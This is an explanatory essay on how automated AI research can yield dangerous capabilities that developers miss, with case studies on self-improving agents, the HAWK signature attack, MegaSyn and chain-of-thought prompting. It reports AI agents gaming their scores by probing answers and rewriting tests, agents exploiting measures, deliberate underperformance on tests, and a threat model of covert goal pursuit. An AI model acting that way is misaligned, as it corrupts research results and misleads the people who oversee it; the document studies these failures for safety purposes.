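# Anticipating dangerous capabilities that emerge from automated AI research

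## What automated AI research is and how a capability can go unrecognised

AI research is the work of developing and improving AI systems. Researchers think of a change that might make a model better or safer, build an experiment to test it, run the experiment on many computer chips, and study the results. Automated AI research is the use of AI to do some or all of that work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from a model that only suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that run the whole process.

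The idea of automated AI research dates back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. The practice is recent but has grown quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

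Automated AI research could produce a model with a harmful capability that its developers don't know about. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has started to measure how much of its research is led by AI. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that one reason is the worry that people may fail to understand how dangerous the resulting models are. Developers choose a model's safeguards according to what they believe it can do, so they will probably not have guarded against a capability they missed.

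### Capability, propensity and related terms

A capability is something a system can do when people set it up and prompt it well, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. A chatbot whose users only ask for recipes may still be able to write a working program. A propensity is what a system tends to do by itself. For example, when a program fails a test, a coding model may tend to rewrite the test so that the program passes. This propensity is poor evidence about whether the model could have repaired the program.

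A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the system used it without authorization. The usual example is finding and exploiting software flaws. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules. The same skill helps defenders find and repair flaws, so developers have good reasons to build it.

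An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code interpreter. In one example Anthropic has described, Claude diagnosed a fault in a software pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The scaffold is everything around the model that makes this possible, meaning the prompts, the tools and the surrounding program. In the pipeline example, it would include the software that passes Claude's commands to a computer and returns the results. A better scaffold can raise what a system can do without changing the model.

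Emergence is the appearance of a capability that was absent or near zero in earlier models and that nobody separately designed. An early example is arithmetic in GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI trained to predict text and published in 2020. The largest version added three-digit numbers correctly about four times in five, while the next largest did so less than one time in ten.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without a public release. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at the leading companies often start working with new models before the public can. One employee interviewed for it described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have written. So a capability may shape the next model before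 anyone outside the company has had a chance to test for it.

### The stages of AI research and how much of each AI does

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. No company publishes the share of each stage that AI does, so estimates for late 2026 have to rely on proxies. Based on these, AI appears to do most of the coding and much of the work of running experiments, but relatively little of the choosing of ideas.

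Choosing ideas covers both inventing them and deciding which deserve computing power. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share in August 2026, though every type had grown since January. Interviews in a later OpenAI study, summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), suggest that agents' role in choosing ideas has since grown somewhat. Researchers credited people with the ideas the study sampled from work on GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. They also complained about the agents' research judgment, but one researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

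Automation has gone furthest in the design stage, which includes writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief on the company's filing with the US securities regulator. According to the same filing, the code each engineer contributed per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving it. These numbers are hard to interpret, because a 45-fold increase in code certainly does not mean a 45-fold increase in progress. Anthropic judged Claude's code somewhat worse than its engineers' in late 2025 and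 roughly equal to it some months later, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

Running an experiment can be as simple as pressing a button, or it can involve spreading a job over many machines and watching for weeks in case it fails. Early in 2026, Chan and colleagues could find little data on how well AI runs experiments. OpenAI has since reported that its agents' output on technical help and on monitoring runs rose notably between January and August. Researchers posted fewer questions in the company's main support channel, and one team stopped holding office hours for struggling colleagues. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had also grown a lot.

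In the analysis stage, models draw charts and look for patterns across many runs. Companies also use language models at very large scale to grade the outputs of other models, a task that once needed human judgment. Humans still do much of the checking, and this has become a constraint. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of Claude's code is now the slowest step at Anthropic.

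A few measures cover more than one stage. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period. Agents also ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, though this doesn't measure the quality of their work.

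Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a different measure for companies to track, namely how much AI research AI itself performs. By the company's index, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but rating error is less likely to explain such a large rise in six months.

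### The disagreement over how far this goes

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automated AI research with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to full automation and then to systems far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress that levels off with AI still short of people in some key areas. Some observers see the use of AI in research as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as the adoption of another software tool, like the move from paper to spreadsheets.

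Workshop participants kept talking past each other because they pictured automated AI research differently. The workshop report describes four of these pictures. In the "explosion" picture, AI takes over a growing share of the work, and each improvement helps produce the next. The boost to productivity starts at perhaps 20% and climbs to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold, while human understanding of the process falls toward zero. In the "fizzle" picture, automation grows in the same way, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the feedback loop, and capabilities level off early.

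The third picture rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up one part of a process. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% would take as long as before, so the whole process would be at most ten times faster. Anthropic has described its code-review bottleneck as an example of this law. In the last picture, the "expanding pie", progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, and people stay central.

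The workshop report is pessimistic that data will settle the disagreement, with some reason, because each camp can explain away evidence against it. Those who expect a plateau can say that any newly automated task was unusually easy to specify and grade, while a failure by AI can be put down to a temporary defect in the tools by those who expect an explosion. The 2026 figures are compatible with both views, since they show heavy automation of coding but little automation of planning, which is what one would expect from Amdahl's law and also in the early part of an explosion. The comparison with spreadsheets now fits less well, because a spreadsheet does not complete a day's research task from a broad prompt.

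Workshop participants also disagreed about whether a system good enough to automate AI research would be good at many other things. Some thought it self-evident that it would be. Others thought that each new field would need costly data of its own, or slow trial and error in the real world. If the first group is right, a company that aims only to build a better AI researcher may also produce a system that is skilled at hacking or biology. On the second view, those skills would come later, leaving some time to respond. Despite these disagreements, participants broadly agreed that explosive scenarios are possible and justify preparing now.

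### Speed and sabotage as separate problems

Much of the CSET dispute is about pace, for which there is separate evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice their earlier rate. Pace alone doesn't determine whether a company recognises a capability. A company could overlook something a model can do even after spending five years on it, or thoroughly test a model it built in three months. But faster development makes overlooking a capability more likely, because it leaves less time for testing and review between models.

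Automated researchers might also work against their developers on purpose. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) traces how this could happen under three conditions: the company uses the system for AI research, the system is highly capable, and it has goals that conflict with the developer's and a propensity to pursue them covertly. Such a system might pass its goals on to its successors. A capability can go unrecognised without the last condition, because researchers can misjudge a model even if every agent involved does exactly what they asked. The two problems overlap when a model deliberately performs badly on a test, but a developer who could rule out sabotage would still have to find out what its models can do.

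### Three ways a capability goes unrecognised

A developer can miss a capability because nobody tested for it, because a test failed to bring it out, or because people saw signs of it and did not understand them. These causes call for different remedies. For example, adding more tests does not help when someone has already read a warning and dismissed it.

Tests cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated and found a way to measure, which can leave large gaps. Toner and colleagues arrange the skills of AI research on a ladder that runs from engineering through conducting experiments and ideation up to strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, for either of the top two rungs. A model could have become very good at setting the direction of a research programme without any known benchmark measuring it. Tests also badly underrepresent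 "messy" tasks, which have vague goals or involve other people, because clean tasks are easier to write and grade.

Where a test does exist, the result depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. A failed test may mean that the model lacks the capability, or that the testers gave it poor prompts, unsuitable tools or too little time. At the time of the CSET workshop, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Some took this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Others blamed the software that connected the models to the computer, and expected performance to jump once it improved. If the second explanation was right, a tester in 2025 who concluded that a model could not use a computer mistook a limit of the software for a limit of the model. An attacker may later find a better set-up that brings out a dangerous capability the testers missed.

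Finally, a capability can go unrecognised because people misinterpret the evidence of it, and this is the hardest case to guard against by testing alone. For example, an agent's log might show it reading a file outside its assigned work area, and an engineer might reasonably but mistakenly blame a wrong permission setting and close the ticket. When METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data on the pace of research at Anthropic, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together, even though they were specialists looking for one particular thing.

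Automation probably makes such misreadings more common. Chan and colleagues note that automated research may produce results people find hard to follow, for instance because they use unfamiliar mathematics. They add that researchers who no longer work with the code themselves may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors. Competition also shortens the time for review. However, AI agents leave extensive logs and written reasoning, companies can monitor them continuously in a way employees would not accept, and other AI systems can help read the records. Whether the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets, widens or narrows will depend on which effect is larger.

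## How automated research produces capabilities nobody specified

Automated research can produce capabilities nobody asked for, which makes missed tests and misread logs more serious. This can happen because much of the research works by trial and selection. A system proposes a change, implements it, scores the result, keeps or discards the change, and builds on whatever it kept. People choose how results are scored but usually don't choose the changes, and a change that raises the score may have other effects.

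### One cycle of the research loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows the loop clearly because its design and results are public. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a program that rewrites its own code to become better at programming. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only when it could prove the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for almost any real system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

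The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The scaffold can change, but the language model stays the same throughout.

At the start of each cycle, the program picks a parent from an archive of the agents produced so far. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, though every agent has some chance of being picked. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature, and writes that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.

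Next, the program scores the new agent on programming problems. It starts with ten, to check that the agent can still edit code, and sets fifty more if it can. An agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit other code, even if it scores worse than its parent. In one run, the line of descent that led to the best agent included two drops in score, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that line early.

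After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark drawn from real software projects, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents could view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts at a problem, and use a language model to choose among them. The researchers hadn't asked for any of these features, only for a higher score. The features are harmless and easy to understand in hindsight, but the same loop would also keep a harmful feature that raised the score.

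### What the systems of 2026 do

The Darwin Gödel Machine has several successors, some of which appear in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). One of them, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next change, which people had written with programming in mind. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a successor that can change this procedure too.

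Their system learned to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper, raising its score from 0 to 0.71, while the original machine typically stayed at 0. Part of the gain came from learning to answer in the required format. The system also gave itself a persistent memory and a way to track its own performance. When the researchers moved it to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems, it was much better at producing improved agents than the version they had started with, although nobody had requested that improvement.

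*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) applied the loop to AI research itself. The system, AIDE², ran by itself for eight days and proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent. It kept a rewrite only if the new agent beat the best earlier one on data hidden from the agent. Seven rewrites passed, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company Weco AI had developed by hand over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the number of improvements varies a lot from run to run.

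The resulting agents are hard to interpret. One accepted mechanism was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed it on past runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice. Someone who only read the code could easily have thought the safeguard worked.

Anthropic has used a similar process for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model can label the training examples. This stands in for a future problem, supervising systems smarter than people. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would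 with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to cheat. They worked out correct answers by changing a single answer, resubmitting the whole set and seeing whether the score rose. On coding problems, they ran the solutions instead of judging whether they would work. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. The best legitimate method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another made no clear difference when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

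In an August follow-up with better safeguards, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known problems, such as deception, and hid some of the tests from them. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, though each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which monitoring detected cheating.

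### General gains, better scaffolds and lower costs

Perhaps the most obvious route to an unspecified capability is a general improvement that carries over to a dangerous field. Skills tend to go together, so selecting for one usually raises others. Suppose, for illustration, that skill at AI research correlates at 0.7 with skill at exploiting software flaws across many versions of a system. If selection raises research skill by 3 standard deviations, the expected rise in the other skill is 0.7 × 3, or 2.1 standard deviations, which a developer who measured only research skill would not see.

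The figure of 2.1 is an average. If both skills follow a normal distribution, the actual rise would fall between about 0.7 and 3.5 in 19 cases out of 20. With a correlation of 0.2, the expected rise would be only 0.6. The calculation also assumes that the correlation holds under strong selection, which it may not. For example, an agent that raises its score by extracting the answers has learned little that would help it on other tasks.

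How far real gains carry over to other tasks depends on the system. AIDE² selected agents on machine learning, algorithm design and the building of other agents, but some of the largest gains appeared in weather forecasting, which was not among the selection tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement procedure, however, was nearly useless for reviewing papers until people adapted it. These results give some support to both sides of the disagreement at the CSET workshop about whether an AI system that is good at AI research would be good at much else. They also suggest that developers should measure transfer to dangerous fields directly, since it is hard to predict from the tasks used for selection.

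A new scaffold can also bring out an ability that a model already had. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from their SWE-bench run and replaced its language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without further training, this model solved 19% of the problems in the original simple scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one, even though the scaffold had evolved around an older model. OpenAI's o3-mini rose only from 23% to 33%, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

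Safety tests can miss capabilities because someone may build a better scaffold after the test. A company that had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the simple scaffold would have measured about a third of what the model could do on these problems. Automated research makes it easy to search for better scaffolds, and sometimes the model can write them itself. When Anthropic asked Claude to attack a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method, Claude ended its first runs by reporting that there was nothing easy to find. After one short message from a researcher, it rewrote its own scaffold to direct the search toward new ideas, and it later found an improved attack.

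Greater efficiency does not in principle create a new ability, but it can reduce the compute an existing one requires. AIDE² gave every version of its agent the same budget, so a version could win by getting more out of each dollar. The final agent did this partly by keeping its prompts short. Its prompt for each language model call was typically about 7 times shorter than the original agent's on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. Total costs may not have fallen as much, because running the experiments also costs money.

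Suppose a task costs $100,000 in compute today and testers stop at $10,000. They will record that the model cannot do the task. If automated research then makes agents ten times more efficient, the same model will succeed within the testers' old budget, and anyone else with $10,000 will be able to use it for the task. The developer may have been trying only to lower its computing bill. A test result is therefore incomplete without the testers' budget, and it can go out of date even if the model never changes.

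### Hazardous findings and the attack on HAWK

Research can also produce a finding that is dangerous in itself. A developer keeps control of a model with a dangerous capability unless someone steals or releases it, but a written finding is much harder to contain because anyone who reads it may be able to use it without the model.

One example is the July 2026 attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a mathematical method for checking that a message came from its apparent sender. HAWK was designed to withstand future quantum computers and had reached the third round of a selection process run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to recover HAWK's secret keys much faster than anyone had thought possible. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60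 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. An attacker who finds a useful symmetry in the lattice, known as a nontrivial automorphism, can turn the problem into one of about half the size. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows how to find such a symmetry and then recover the key by solving the standard problem of finding the shortest vector in a lattice, here one with *n*/2 + 1 dimensions. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical.

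The researcher working with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The human contribution was mostly project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas. Two of the model's agents investigated the key idea, and one dismissed it as infeasible while the other found a way to make it work.

Specialists had partly foreseen the result. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that an attacker who knew a nontrivial automorphism could halve the number of bits of security. They did not have a usable one, and their work increased confidence in HAWK's revised design. Van Gent now thinks that only one modest step was missing, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. *Cryptography Engineering*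 (2026) likewise argues that the attack used well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics, but finds this concerning because many other schemes may have weaknesses that existing tools would expose if someone applied them thoroughly enough.

No one was harmed, because HAWK was not in use. Anthropic told the designers in June, before publication, and they later withdrew the scheme from the selection process. The researchers had asked for an attack, so the case is weak evidence that AI produces hazardous findings when nobody is looking for them. It is better evidence that general mathematical ability can lead to such findings at modest cost. Anthropic notes that within a year language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. The same work on a scheme that banks or governments relied on would have produced a result that was unsafe to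 publish.

The HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered a key. The improved attack on weakened AES would take far too long to test by running it. Claude found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. During such a delay, a developer may have a hazardous finding without knowing whether it is real.

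### Open-endedness and the limits of foresight

The HAWK designers knew which kind of discovery would hurt them. A harder case is a system whose outputs become more surprising the longer it runs. Researchers call such a system open-ended, and *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the term formally. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as scientific findings or successive versions of an agent, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting the artifact at a later time *T* from everything seen up to time *t*, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

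Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later time *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Novelty means that an observer who stops learning will always later encounter something harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the system's history always helps the observer predict what comes next. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because an observer soon learns everything about it that can be learned. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, every switch may be a surprise, but the system is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

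Open-endedness also depends on how long the system is observed. Hughes and colleagues discuss an agent that learned to play a huge variety of simulated games. It kept acquiring surprising skills for about a month of training and then levelled off, a pattern they call finite open-endedness.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) build on this definition in a position paper, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. Let R(*t*, *T*) be the harm that an observer at time *t* expects from the artifact at time *T*, and let ε be the most harm that the observer will accept. A safety judgement fails if there are times *t* < *t*′ < *t*″ for which

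R(*t*, *t*′) ≤ ε and R(*t*, *t*″) > ε.

An early version of a system can be acceptable even if a later one is not. A company might test the third version of a research agent, find it safe, and wrongly assume the result applies to the thirtieth. It therefore seems right to keep testing a system as it changes.

However, the condition misses the most worrying case. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time *t*, so an observer who could work them out would already see that the later artifact is too dangerous. A capability goes unrecognised when the observer's estimate for the later artifact is low but the true harm is high. Describing that failure requires comparing the estimate with the actual harm, or with what a better-informed observer would expect.

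A system that produces novel results will also not necessarily do harm. Sheth and colleagues treat harm as a separate quantity, and the definition of open-endedness does not link it to novelty. A program that composes ever stranger melodies could be open-ended and harmless. To conclude that an automated research system is dangerous, one must also assume that it is likely to discover dangerous things. That assumption is plausible for a system that works on software, mathematics or biology, because those fields contain such things. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended search can also help with safety, for example by generating varied attacks against a model before real attackers do.

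A system that is unpredictable to a fixed observer may be more predictable to a developer, who keeps learning. Learnability guarantees that this improves the developer's predictions. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) suggest in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that open-ended search may also have broader regularities that people could use to steer it. They point to biological evolution, in which separate lineages have sometimes arrived at similar solutions, though they regard the evidence on how predictable evolution is as mixed. The HAWK case fits this more hopeful view, since people who had studied the scheme closely knew which missing piece to worry about.

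The definition only partly supports this hope. Learnability requires only that predictions improve, and they may improve too slowly to be useful before the next version arrives. The observer also chooses which features of an artifact to predict, so a team that tracks only research scores could become very good at forecasting them while learning nothing about its agents' hacking skills. Hughes and colleagues point out that if the artifacts become too complex for people to understand, the system is no longer learnable and so no longer counts as open-ended for human observers. The definition therefore excludes the systems that people understand least, which may need the most attention.

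### Objectives and incentives

Surprises can also arise when a system's incentives differ from what its designer wants. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels. The ideal objective is what the designer really wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. The agents' own incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn and act for themselves.

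Ecoffet and colleagues use evolution as their main example, treating it as if its ideal objective were to produce beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, not intelligence. The humans it produced have their own incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire, which once served reproduction fairly well, but people now use birth control and die of obesity. Ecoffet and colleagues do not think such divergence is always bad, since much of what people value, including art and justice, came from pursuing ends other than reproduction. However, it does make the products of a search harder to control.

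In the weak-to-strong experiment, the goal was a reliable way to supervise stronger models, but the score was the share of the performance gap recovered. Extracting the test answers raised the score without advancing the goal. AIDE² changed the agents' own tendencies. On programming tasks outside the selection benchmark, the share of cases in which an agent exploited the visible measure without achieving the real goal fell from 55% to 32% over the run, even though the grade never measured this behaviour. Hidden data may have favoured more honest solutions, but Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites were responsible. The change was welcome, but a loop with poorer grading might have made the agents exploit the measure more often.

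These examples mostly concern propensity, while the routes described earlier concern capability. An agent with exactly the incentives its designer intended could still acquire a dangerous skill, because the skill helps with the intended work.

### Does a fixed score prevent surprises?

Most automated research today is not open-ended in the formal sense. The Darwin Gödel Machine pursued a higher score on a fixed benchmark and could not change its own rules for choosing parent agents. The *Hyperagents* experiments kept the task sets and language models fixed, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and that this outcome is not inevitable. One could reasonably object that arguments about endless novelty have little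 to do with such systems.

The objection succeeds against the strongest claims about unpredictability. A fixed score limits what the loop selects for, and progress on it eventually runs out. It also gives the developer a natural point to test each version the loop keeps. But a fixed score does not determine how the loop raises it. The weak-to-strong agents had a single, precisely defined score and still found tricks that no researcher had predicted. A loop with one unchanging target can produce better scaffolds, lower costs and gains that carry over to other fields.

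Scoring criteria also stay fixed only for the length of a run. When models master a benchmark, developers replace it with a harder one, and they train new models on new data. Over several years, a company's people and AI systems together may look much more open-ended than any single experiment. Zhang and colleagues propose automating the changes in tasks too, by letting the tasks evolve alongside the agents.

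People still do much of the work of setting research directions. Import AI (2026), an April issue of a newsletter on AI research, discusses the weak-to-strong project and identifies the main open question as when machines will be able to propose research directions effectively. In that project, agents did better when people gave each of them a different starting direction, because otherwise they converged on a few similar ideas. By August, Chen and colleagues had found that starting from an experienced researcher's idea gave their agents no advantage. But people had chosen the ten problems and the benchmarks, and the agents could not change either.

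## Cases in which a capability was recognised late

Developers and researchers have recognised important capabilities late several times, sometimes in systems much simpler than the research agents of 2026. Four cases since 2020 are documented well enough to show who noticed the capability and roughly when. The first two happened before AI did much AI research, but they are unusually clear examples of a missing test and of a test that failed to bring out what a model could do.

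### A drug-discovery program that proposed toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs to treat rare and communicable diseases. Its program MegaSyn generates candidate molecules and scores each on how likely it is to have a desired effect. The company normally used toxicity data to steer the program away from molecules with dangerous side effects.

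In 2020, the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a talk on how someone might misuse drug-discovery software. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had the company's program, MegaSyn, reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours, on a computer from 2015, the program proposed 40,000 molecules. Some were known chemical weapons, and the program predicted that many of the new molecules would be even more toxic. Urbina found it surreal how closely the work resembled an ordinary search for drugs.

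The team had spent decades using computers to improve human health and had not considered that the company's software could be used to create biochemical weapons. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote, in a passage quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The capability went unrecognised because nobody had tested for it. The test took only one night, but nobody ran it until people who think about weapons professionally raised the question.

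Nobody has established when the software first became good enough, so it is hard to say how long the capability existed before then. The team presented its findings at the conference and published them in March 2022.

It is also uncertain how dangerous the capability was. Ekins and Urbina worried that they had already crossed an ethical line, so they did not narrow the list further, and nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, concludes that the team showed how easily such a program can be redirected, but did not show that the molecules were toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory did not work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that such a fast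 search could still speed up the making of a weapon. These views are compatible, since the program sped up only one of the steps towards a weapon, proposing molecules.

The case applies fairly directly to automated research. A developer that penalises a research agent for writing code with security flaws needs a scoring method that detects the flaws, and someone could use the same method to reward them.

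### Step-by-step prompting

OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. It could add small numbers, but it failed at most multiplication and at problems with several steps. In July, some of its first users, including players of AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game that ran on the model, discovered that it often reached the right answer when they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, an online reference page about the technique, nobody had predicted this, and several groups of researchers later rediscovered it.

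In January 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with its reasoning written out. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and Google PaLM models on a set of school mathematics problems, with no further training.

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were unnecessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the model's answer, then used a second prompt to get the final number. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the score of a newer GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The score depended heavily on the wording. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave only 18.8%.

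Because that model was newer, its scores don't show what the GPT-3 of 2020 could do. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original models, in four sizes, on the same problems. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. They gave each model eight examples, either with answers only or with the steps written out.

| Parameters | Score with answers only | Score with steps written out |
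|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| 175 billion | 8.1% | 44.3% |

A tester who gave the largest model ordinary examples would have concluded that it could solve about one problem in twelve, when it could solve more than two in five by writing out the steps. This difference between what a test brings out and what the model can do, called the elicitation gap, was at least 36 percentage points. Tests on the smaller models would not have revealed the gap in advance, because writing out the steps helped those models little or not at all.

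The gain is large partly because errors compound across steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a problem has *n* steps that must all be right, the model answers correctly with probability *pⁿ*. On a five-step problem, a model that is 90% reliable on each step succeeds 59% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable succeeds 95% of the time. Writing the steps out probably makes each one easier, because the model can look back at what it has already written. *NN Inner Monologue* suggests that the text serves as a working memory that the model otherwise lacks.

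Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations. The extra text might simply have given the model more computation to work with, so they had it print a row of dots before answering. Or a prompt containing reasoning might have helped the model recall relevant knowledge, so they had it give the reasoning after the answer. Neither version did noticeably better than ordinary prompting. The improvement seems to have depended on the model writing out the actual steps before answering.

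How late the recognition came depends on who is counted. Users found the technique within about two months of the model's release, but the paper by Wei and colleagues came 20 months after the release. The delay may well have done little harm to the research field as a whole, if people inside AI companies had discussed the idea long before the paper and it caught on once models were good enough to benefit. But the original GPT-3 was already good enough to benefit, so a test with ordinary prompts would still have underestimated that model.

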